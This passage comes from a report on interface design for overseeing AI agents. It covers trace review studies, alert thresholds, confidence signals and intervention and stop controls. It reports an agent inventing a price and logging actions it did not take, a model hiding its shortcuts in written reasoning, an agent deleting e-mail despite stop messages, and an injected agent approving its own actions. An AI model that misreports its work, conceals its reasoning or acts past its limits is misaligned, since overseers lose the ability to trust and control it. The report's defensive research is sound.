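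In the same experiment, a display with more information took less effort to use. One group saw only the final scores as bars, while another also saw how each score was calculated, through simple symbols and sums above the bars. The second group decided in 15.7 seconds, compared with 19.9 for the first, and rated their workload at 53 out of 100, compared with 59. Participants who saw only the final scores presumably had to reconstruct the calculation to check it.

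Summaries of the wider literature disagree about whether transparency improves performance. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also found that people depended more on the automation. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The findings are hard to compare partly because researchers use "transparency" for anything from a warning about fog to a full calculation. Most of these experiments also used students and short tasks, though some studies tested professionals. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested 34 nautical navigators with a system for avoiding collisions. The related dissertation, *Agent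 Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and performance but not on workload.

### What operators miss in an agent's trace

The displays in these experiments fit on one screen and described one choice at a time. An agent that browses the web can produce a trace of dozens of steps, each with text and a screenshot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research on how people check such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that operates a web browser.

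In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online cart, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could see the agent's plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Many found this wordy and repetitive. Among completed attempts, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes, and ten of twelve for the aquarium. The most common aquarium error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

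The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation design gave a short written justification, with phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots. The specification design omitted the process and listed requirements (what had to be true for the answer to be correct) and assumptions (choices the agent had made that affected the answer). For the aquarium, one requirement might be that the price covers two adults and two children, and one assumption might be that the family does not live in Washington State. The researchers wrote these summaries by hand, which let them test the designs before building software to generate them.

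Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others, and participants went back to the full trace more often when using it. Each design was tested on a different set of three tasks, so easier errors may explain part of the specification's lead. Participants liked the specification best on average, but the eight who ranked the designs for checking answers put the original trace first because of its detail.

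### Faster checking and false confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the trace. When participants clicked on a requirement or assumption, they saw the step and screenshot behind it, with the relevant passage highlighted. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

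| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | -0.29 |
| Time per answer when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | -0.65 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The times within each group had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation. Hedges' g, a measure of effect size, is this ratio corrected for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

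Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and made the two extra correct judgements by rejecting fewer right answers. This is a disappointing result for oversight, because participants caught no more errors and were more confident when they missed one.

A sample of 12 is useful for discovering problems. If a design confuses one user in four, the chance that at least one of 12 participants will encounter the problem is about 97% (1 − 0.75¹²). But a sample of 12 is too small to measure an effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from -0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for the time to catch an error includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes it,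 with a lower bound of 0.01. These last two comparisons also include only the judgements in which participants caught or missed an error, respectively, so they may compare different people and tasks under each interface.

The study setting may also have hidden a benefit. Participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference in results between the two interfaces. Several wanted an easier way to check because they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

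### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." They were often right about the overall process. For example, visiting the aquarium's website, finding both prices and multiplying is a sound way to compare annual passes with daily tickets, but the agent had made up a price in one step.

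A sensible process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because agents usually follow one even when they are wrong. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its process looks reasonable 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise the operator's estimate that the answer is right only from 70% to about 72%. A screenshot of the actual youth price would be much stronger evidence, since an invented figure would seldom match it.

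This also explains why the right level of detail is hard to choose. A summary leaves out the small steps where errors occur, and a complete log hides them among hundreds of harmless ones. Leaving out the process altogether doesn't solve the problem, because some participants felt lost without it, and one found that the specification broke up the context. Participants wanted an overview from which they could open the evidence for any item, which the third interface provided. It made checking somewhat quicker, but operators still had to decide which items to check, and several focused on those that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic.

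A trace also shows only what the agent did. Participants wanted to know which sources it had not consulted and what it had looked for but not found. One pointed out that a reader who follows the agent's citations can check each fact without learning that a better source exists.

### Whether the trace is true

An operator who reads the whole trace carefully can still be misled if the trace is false. In the pizza task, one participant asked for side dishes as well, and the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read and believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items. An interface can expose this kind of error by showing the cart itself.

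An agent's stated reasons are much harder to check. A photograph can confirm that the courier went to the wrong door, but not that this is why the agent paid. Language models can produce plausible explanations that do not match the process behind their output, and training can increase the mismatch. In "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely", Google (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, and the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Operators can use an agent's stated reasons to decide where to look, but should base their approval on evidence that does not come from the agent.

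### Rules for the designer

The two older approaches work best together. The agent's account tells the operator what the agent was trying to do, and an independent record tells her what happened. For the refund agent, a designer could list the requirements and put both beside each one:

| Requirement or assumption | Agent's account | Observed result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel did not reach the customer | The photograph shows the wrong door | Courier's photograph, next to earlier ones from the same address | For the overseer to judge |
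| The customer gets back no more than she paid | No earlier refund | Bank record: £80 already returned | Contradicted |
| The customer wants money, not a replacement (assumption) | Inferred from her complaint | Her message mentions neither | Unknown |

In the third Microsoft study, the ticks in the status column were based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A tick should appear only when something other than the agent's statement supports it, and "not found" should look different from "contradicted". Given the aquarium errors, estimates and substitutions should probably come first in the list of assumptions, ahead of minor choices such as the order in which the agent visited two websites.

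Each entry should link to the step behind it. The interface should show calculations in a form the operator can check without redoing them, as in the vehicle displays with symbols and sums. The designer should leave out details the operator cannot interpret, or explain what they mean for the decision. For example, the convoy's assistant could have shown whether the fog was likely to last until the vehicles arrived, instead of showing "1 hour".

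The evidence for these rules is uneven. Experiments support showing reasons and predictions in a readable form, at least for helping people accept good advice. The case for showing requirements and assumptions rests on small studies. The Microsoft studies did not test an independent column of observed results, and they used annotations prepared by hand. A working product would need software to extract the requirements, find the evidence and set the status, and that software would make mistakes.

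## How can the interface warn the operator of a failure in time?

Even a good display helps only if the operator looks at the right part of it in time. Designers can tell her beforehand where the system tends to fail, show her the system's confidence while it works, or have a separate monitor interrupt her when it detects a possible problem. A warning comes in time if she can notice it, understand it and act before the harm becomes irreversible. If the refund agent's payments go out at five o'clock, she can act on a warning at noon but usually not on one at 4:59.

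### Knowing the weak points beforehand

An overseer who knows that the refund agent often misreads courier photographs can concentrate on those cases. Researchers look for types of task on which a language model fails unusually often, describe them in words and teach users the descriptions. When Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried this kind of teaching in 2023, people classified images more accurately with an AI's help, but did no better on exam-style questions with help from GPT-3.5.

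Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They measured each candidate pattern's coverage (the share of the model's errors it accounts for) and error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones). They counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong. On 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, covering 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%, so a user who learned it perfectly would be forewarned of only about one error in nine. Both models are old, and if newer models' errors are even more scattered, a list of weak points will help even less.

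Automated methods had mixed success in finding patterns the researchers already knew about. In a user study, teaching people the patterns helped them predict when the model would fail, but did not make the person and model more accurate together. Someone can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Not knowing the right answer matters less to an overseer who can hold a payment and pass the case to a colleague.

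*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, recommends showing people where the AI has succeeded and failed as they work, rather than relying only on a summary given beforehand. The refund interface could show, for instance, that the overseer reversed nine of the last 40 decisions about missing parcels but only one of 200 about wrong sizes. Such a record stays current when the supplier replaces the model, though it counts only the mistakes that somebody found.

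### Showing doubt during the work

During the task, the interface can show the projected result of the work, for example that refunds for missing parcels will reach twice their usual total by evening. It can also show the system's confidence in each decision. The vehicle and ship experiments found little overall benefit from confidence labels, but an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) suggests that the benefit depends a lot on which decisions carry the warning.

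In their puzzle, a human helper describes pieces to an AI worker, which picks them out and places them where the helper cannot see. The 210 participants took the helper's position, read recorded exchanges, and said whether they would accept each move or step in. The worker had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
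|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a plain description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. Expressing doubt in the right places cut acceptance of wrong moves by the same amount again, but the researchers could identify those places only because they knew the answers.

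Warnings based on the model's own uncertainty were a poor substitute. They flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the warnings were correct. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so random warnings would have been correct nearly as often. In separate tests, three models' uncertainty rose when instructions were vague but hardly rose when the researchers added similar-looking pieces, even though errors increased from 19% to 50%. The models tended to choose a lookalike with almost as much confidence as the right piece. An agent could likewise confuse two contracts called "final.pdf" without the interface showing any uncertainty.

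### What people catch by watching

Without a useful warning, the operator has to notice a failure herself. People interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said they had to watch an agent constantly to catch its errors as they happened, and most were unsure when to check.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested live watching on web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on the other eight. The researchers used recordings of the agent to avoid delays and differences between runs. Participants could pause the video, let it continue to approve the agent's actions, or skip it to object. The researchers did not mention dark patterns beforehand.

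Participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent for ten of the patterns, equally often for four and less often for two. (Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, which seems to include the ties.) Much of the credit belongs to the agent, however. In an earlier phase without people, Operator had avoided eleven of the patterns by itself, so an overseer who did nothing would have done well on those. On the other five it had stopped to ask the user for confirmation, and these are the better test of oversight:

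| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The average rises from 33% to 54%, so overseers still let through nearly half of these manipulations. The study split 22 participants between the two conditions, about eleven in each, so one person can change a percentage by about nine points.

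Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. When watching the agent, they reported noticing no dark patterns in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this difference to attentional tunnelling, in which a person follows the agent's chosen path and loses sight of the rest of the page. One participant said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on a split screen, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons. The percentages may not hold for a live agent, because participants watched recordings they could not take control of, and real websites often combine several manipulations.

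Checking the work closely afterwards has a similar weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked an agent's programming work and were often highly confident while missing silent failures (errors that produce no visible sign).

### The arithmetic of alerts

A monitor can watch agents continuously and alert the operator only when something looks wrong, but if harmful actions are rare, most of its alerts may be false. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions in a working day, and 100 of them (1%) are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones will raise 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts will be true.

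Most monitors give each action a suspicion score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. The next table shows the effect of moving one monitor's threshold. It assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful actions form two bell curves of equal width.

| Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
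|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 2,078 | 5% |
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 73 | 27 | 99 | 172 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 57 | 10 | 53 | 81% |

At two minutes per alert, checking the alerts takes about 69 hours at the most sensitive setting and under two hours at the least sensitive. Only a better monitor, whose two curves overlap less, can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time.

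In principle, an alert is worth checking if the probability of harm times the loss prevented exceeds the cost of the check. If a check costs £2 and can prevent a mistaken £80 refund, the overseer should check any refund with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. This calculation assumes that she checks the 500th alert as carefully as the first.

If only 15% of a monitor's alerts are right, the operator will probably learn to dismiss them all, since doing so makes her correct 85% of the time. This is often called the cry-wolf effect. Warnings also change how people treat cases without one. In the puzzle experiment, when the model wrongly flagged correct moves as doubtful, acceptance of those moves dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong moves it failed to flag rose from 56% to 62%. That small rise could be chance, but it would make sense for people to take the lack of a warning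 as a sign that a move is right. The experiment lasted less than half an hour for most participants, too short to show how distrust builds up over weeks of work.

### What process plants learned about alarms

In 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours beforehand, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). A safety bulletin from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, reports that an alarm went off every two to three seconds and that too many of the alarms were poorly categorised. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users that publishes a widely used guide to alarm systems, warns in *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* that the volume of alarms can itself cause failures by overloading the operator.

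Plants now limit both what counts as an alarm and how many an operator receives. IChemE guidance reserves the word "alarm" for signals of a problem that requires the operator to act. It defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Typical targets based on the EEMUA guide, reproduced by the control-system maker Emerson, are an average of one or two alarms per ten minutes, with floods less than 1% of the time. Many plants miss these targets. In a 20-minute sample published by Emerson, operators acted on two of eight new alarms and ignored 12 older ones that were still active. The sample is short and Emerson sells alarm software, so it only illustrates how operators can respond to a crowded alarm list.

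By these standards, the imagined monitor is unusable at its original setting. Its 585 alerts over an eight-hour day average about 12 every ten minutes, which is a continuous flood. Raising the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of harmless actions still produces almost four alerts every ten minutes. Only the strictest setting in the table meets the target, and it misses 57 of the 100 harmful actions. The exact limits may not apply here, because an alert about a refund may take less time to resolve than one about a pressure vessel.

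Graded alarms ease this conflict by giving different scores different treatment:

| Treatment | Alerts | Harmful actions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the operator at once | 53 | 43 (81%) |
| Add to a list she reviews every hour | 119 | 30 (25%) |
| Leave for a batch review before the money goes out | 413 | 17 (4%) |

The operator now gets about one interruption every ten minutes, and the system still catches 90 harmful actions if she works through both lists. The designer should also consider severity and urgency. A doubtful £500 refund that will be paid in ten minutes should rank above a probable £5 error that the shop can correct tomorrow.

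Three other practices suit AI agents well. HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An alert such as "Bank has already returned £80 on this order: hold or release the payment" meets this standard better than "Unusual activity detected", which doesn't tell the overseer what to do. The Norwegian guide *Principles for alarm systems design* describes aggregated alarms, which combine several basic alarms into one more precise message. If a faulty rule causes 200 wrong refunds, the overseer needs one alert about the rule. The guide also calls for key alarms, which are important alarms selected to stay visible and usable during an overload.

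The comparison has limits. A pressure alarm normally goes off when a measurement passes a fixed value, and engineers can plan the operator's response in advance. An AI monitor often has to judge whether an action fits the user's intentions, so both the alert and its explanation may be wrong. Agents can also delete a file or send a message before the operator can read an alert, so the warning comes too late unless the system holds the action until the operator responds.

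### Where the warning signals come from

The easiest signal to obtain is the agent's stated confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal on 100 difficult programming tasks, using three models that newer ones have since replaced. A second copy of each model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 35% and 22% of their solutions, respectively, were correct.

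Developers can correct a consistent exaggeration by rescaling the numbers, but it matters more for an alert that failures get lower scores than successes. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The reviews had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though the differences were within the margin of error. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a signal with an AUROC of 0.62 would have to flag about 80% of successes to catch 90% of failures. The imagined monitor, which flags 5% of successes, has an AUROC of about 0.98.

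Falling confidence during a task was no better at predicting failure. For two of the models, confidence dropped in most runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An interface that alerted the operator to every drop would mostly waste her time.

Training may improve this signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for confidence that matches the eventual outcome. The agent learned to identify early which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. It did not become worse at the tasks. The evidence comes from small models in text-based environments.

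Checking outputs against a test suite or the bank's records catches only the problems somebody thought to check for. A second model can look for a wider range of problems. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs, the share of failed solutions that the models rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in correct and failed solutions alike, so the model got no better at telling them apart. Developers can also train classifiers, which are models that score actions by how closely they resemble labelled examples of harmful and harmless behaviour. Classifiers are fast enough to screen every action, but may miss a kind of failure that was absent from the examples.

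Monitoring an agent by reading its written reasoning is getting harder. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This is one reason developers are building monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing its output.

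One method translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstruction is more accurate when the description preserves more information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so. However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and the researchers used other methods to confirm their findings.

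Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in its products. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations becomes more urgent as written reasoning reveals less.

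## Which controls does the operator need to intervene?

An operator who gets a warning in time still needs a control that fits the problem. If the refund agent has misread one photograph, she only has to change that decision. If it is paying the wrong customers every few seconds, she has to halt it before looking for the cause. The table lists interventions in order, from those that leave most of the work with the agent to the one that ends the agent's work.

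| Intervention | What the operator must know first | State afterwards | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | That it is wrong, and what would be right | Agent continues as before | The same error recurs in the next case |
| Give guidance | What the agent has misunderstood | Agent continues with a new instruction | It misreads, ignores or later loses the instruction |
| Edit the plan | Which steps remain, and which depend on others | Agent follows a new plan | Finished steps still reflect the old plan |
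| Pause | That waiting is safer than continuing | Agent waits, ready to resume | Deadlines pass, and jobs elsewhere continue |
| Take over | The state of the task and how to do it | Operator works, agent waits | Agent resumes with an outdated picture |
| Undo | Which actions took effect, and what followed from them | Earlier state, at least in part | Some effects remain, or the agent repeats them |
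| Withdraw permissions | Which accounts and tools the agent uses | Agent runs without access | It finds another route, or other work breaks |
| Stop | That continuing is dangerous | No agent running, work half-finished | Jobs elsewhere continue, and a restart repeats work |

An operator can pause an agent on a mere suspicion, but she has to understand the task to edit a plan well, even though pausing is the stronger intervention. The pause control should therefore be the easiest to reach, and resuming should be easy enough that she doesn't hesitate to pause.

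### Intervention, shutdown and reconfiguration

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervenability" for a system's capacity to let people change its behaviour for a limited time or in a single case. The system then returns to normal. This definition of intervention is narrower than the usual one because it excludes both a full shutdown and a permanent change to the system, which Herrmann calls reconfiguration. His taxonomy has six levels, shown here with examples from the clothes shop:

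| Level | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system or rejects a decision until something changes | Holds one refund until the courier replies |
| 2 | Takes detailed control or changes one decision | Cuts a refund from £80 to £40 |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | Tells the agent to disregard a faulty delivery scan |
| 4 | Makes such a change to explore its effects | Loosens the photograph check to see whether the decision changes |
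| 5 | Changes how the system will handle a future period or type of case | Holds all claims about one courier until Monday |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes or cases | Holds refunds and the replacement orders that depend on them |

Herrmann orders the levels by the mental effort needed to plan an intervention and follow its effects. He derived them from a psychological theory of how people regulate their actions and did not test them with users. He found no complete interface of this kind to study, only isolated examples such as the party button on a heating system. The taxonomy is useful as a checklist of controls, but the order of difficulty is still a hypothesis.

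Herrmann distinguishes intervention from shutdown using the example of emergency braking assistants in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would come back on and signal that it was active again.

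Turning the knob on an office coffee machine to get one stronger cup is an intervention, and the next person should still get the usual strength. If nearly everyone turns the knob, someone should reconfigure the machine by changing its standard setting. Likewise, if the refund overseer keeps overriding the same rule, the shop should fix the rule. Herrmann therefore recommends that the interface record each intervention and let the operator note her reason.

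Automatic resumption suits the truck because driving without the assistant is more dangerous than driving with it. It would be a bad default for a refund agent that has been paying the wrong people, since the faulty rule would still be there when the timer ran out. That agent should stay paused until the overseer confirms it can continue.

### Editing plans and sharing control

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research interface that combines several of these controls. The agent first proposes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and the agent starts work only when she accepts the plan. She can pause the agent at any time, send it a message, or immediately take control by clicking in the browser they share. The agent also asks for approval before taking actions it classes as irreversible or visiting websites outside a permitted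 list.

The researchers used a second language model as a simulated user to test how much help improves an agent's results. The agent alone succeeded on 30.3% of 162 question-answering tasks. With a simulated user that had extra information about each task, success rose to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. In 18% of tasks, the agent had no final answer and the simulated user supplied one, so the gain does not come from steering alone. The experiment does not show whether a real user would notice a problem and step in without being asked.

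In the study with the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks, the 12 participants gave Magentic-UI an average of 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Many edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. Edits during the run worked less reliably, and three participants complained that the agent had not taken their changes into account. Four wanted to correct a step the agent had already finished and rerun the task from that point.

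*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research assistant built into a document editor. The user can assign each step of a plan to herself or to the agent, correct the result of any finished step, and rerun the steps after it. She can run the whole plan at once or make the agent pause after each step. If she changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

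In a lab study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They gave Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. Some went step by step to stop early errors from spreading, while others let the agent run ahead and corrected it later. In the lab most people gave nearly every step to the agent, but seven who used Cocoa for a week in their own projects kept more steps for themselves. The steering ratings measure how much control participants felt they had, and the main task was searching the literature, where a wrong step does little harm.

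CowPilot, a browser extension, lets the user take over in the middle of a task. It highlights the agent's next action for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the user objects (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025). This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If she rejects the action, she can do the step herself and then hand control back. CowPilot adds a record of what she did to the agent's history, so the agent does not resume with outdated information.

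| 27 web tasks | Success | Steps by the person | Steps by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Person and Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |

A person doubled the stronger model's success rate by doing about one step in seven. People working with the weaker model did worse than they did alone. However, the users were three of the researchers, who knew the system and were watching for mistakes. An ordinary user who looked away for six seconds would miss the chance to object.

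### Whether the agent follows a correction

A new instruction helps only if the agent applies it to the work already under way. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tested whether agents do this, using six models from 2025 on 165 web tasks. The agent received an incomplete or mistaken request, did about 60% of the work, and then received a message that added a requirement, corrected an error or removed a condition.

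When the message corrected an error, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 54% of the tasks, compared with 2% when the correction never arrived. When the message added a requirement, it completed 55%, compared with 13% without the message. Mistral Large 3 did worst with added requirements, completing about 23%. Agents that succeeded usually did so within ten actions of the message. In up to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model, an added requirement caused an agent to fail where it would otherwise have succeeded. The main comparison is with agents that never got the message, rather than agents that had the full request from the start, so some of the other failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks. Newer models may do better.

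After correcting an agent, the operator should check that it applied the correction, because an agent may acknowledge a change without acting on it. In one case, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old address in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. An interface could guard against this by listing the fields, files and finished steps that the agent has updated since the correction.

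People who edit an agent's earlier work face the same uncertainty. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers who build teams of agents. It saves each agent's state before every message, so the developer can return to any message, rewrite it and rerun the work from there. The earlier version stays visible for comparison.

Eight people with experience of language models had 30 minutes each to steer a failed run to the right answer, and two succeeded. Participants rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5 on average, but they often could not tell whether an edit had worked. Agents sometimes carried on as before, and a model can give different answers to the same input, so a better result might have been luck. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the run. This suggests that correcting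 an early mistake is more effective than adding instructions after the agent has built on it, though two successes are weak evidence.

### What makes a stop control work

In February 2026 an AI agent was deleting the e-mail of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. PC Gamer reported that Yue wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone", and said she had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails.

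The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation and described her screenshot. She had told the agent to suggest e-mails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its record of the conversation to make room for more. Yue said this caused the instruction to be lost. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. By 6:03 she had sent three more messages telling it to stop, but it continued to issue commands. The account rests on her own posts, and nobody has published a technical investigation.

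Yue could only send messages from her phone. A "stop" message is a request that the model has to read and obey. A real stop control acts on the software that runs the model, or on the accounts the model uses, and works whatever the model does. Limits on the agent's authority also need to work independently of the model. If Yue had given the agent permission to read e-mail but not to delete it, the agent could have lost her instruction without doing any damage.

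The agent must also be unable to operate the controls. In a security test, the Magentic-UI researchers switched off the system's protections and put hidden instructions on a web page. The agent followed them, logged in to its own control interface and approved its own actions. With the normal protections on, none of the 24 attack scenarios succeeded.

The number of harmful actions an agent takes is roughly its rate of work multiplied by the total time needed for the operator to notice the problem and reach the control, and for the control to work. An agent that deletes two e-mails a second would delete 360 in the three minutes covered by Yue's messages. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, it would delete 30. A rate limit helps even when the operator reacts slowly, as long as it counts e-mails rather than commands, because a single command can empty a folder before anyone has time to press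 pause. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that one high-level command can replace many clicks, which makes each mistake more serious.

Emergency stops on machinery raise similar problems, and the international standard for them, ISO 13850, requires the stop function to be available at all times and to override all other functions. Depending on the machine, it either cuts the power to the moving parts at once or brings them to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. The control stays engaged until someone resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The standard treats the emergency stop as a backup that cannot replace guards and other protective measures.

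Most of this applies to agents. The equivalent of cutting the power is ending the agent's process and blocking its access to accounts. In a controlled halt, the control blocks new actions and either lets the current one finish or reverses it. This suits an agent that is halfway through moving a database, while an agent emptying an inbox should lose its access at once. After either kind of stop, the agent should stay off until the operator restarts it, even if the computer reboots. The comparison doesn't hold for work the agent has already passed to other computers, like the deletion job in the shared-drive example.

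### Half-finished work

Suppose the overseer stops the refund agent while it is working through ten refunds of £80 each.

| Refunds | State when she presses stop | What halting the agent does | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (£320) | Paid | Nothing | Check them, and ask for any wrong payments back |
| 1 (£80) | Sent, with no reply from the payment service | Nothing | Find out whether the money left |
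| 2 (£160) | Scheduled at the payment service for five o'clock | Nothing | Cancel them there before five |
| 3 (£240) | Not sent | Keeps the agent from sending them | Decide whether to pay |

Halting the agent holds back only £240 of the £800. A stop control that also cancels scheduled payments would hold back £400. The message "Agent stopped" would be true in both cases, but the overseer could not learn from it how many payments had gone out. If the message were "Agent stopped: 4 paid, 1 unknown, 5 held", she would know what to check, as long as the figures come from the payment service.

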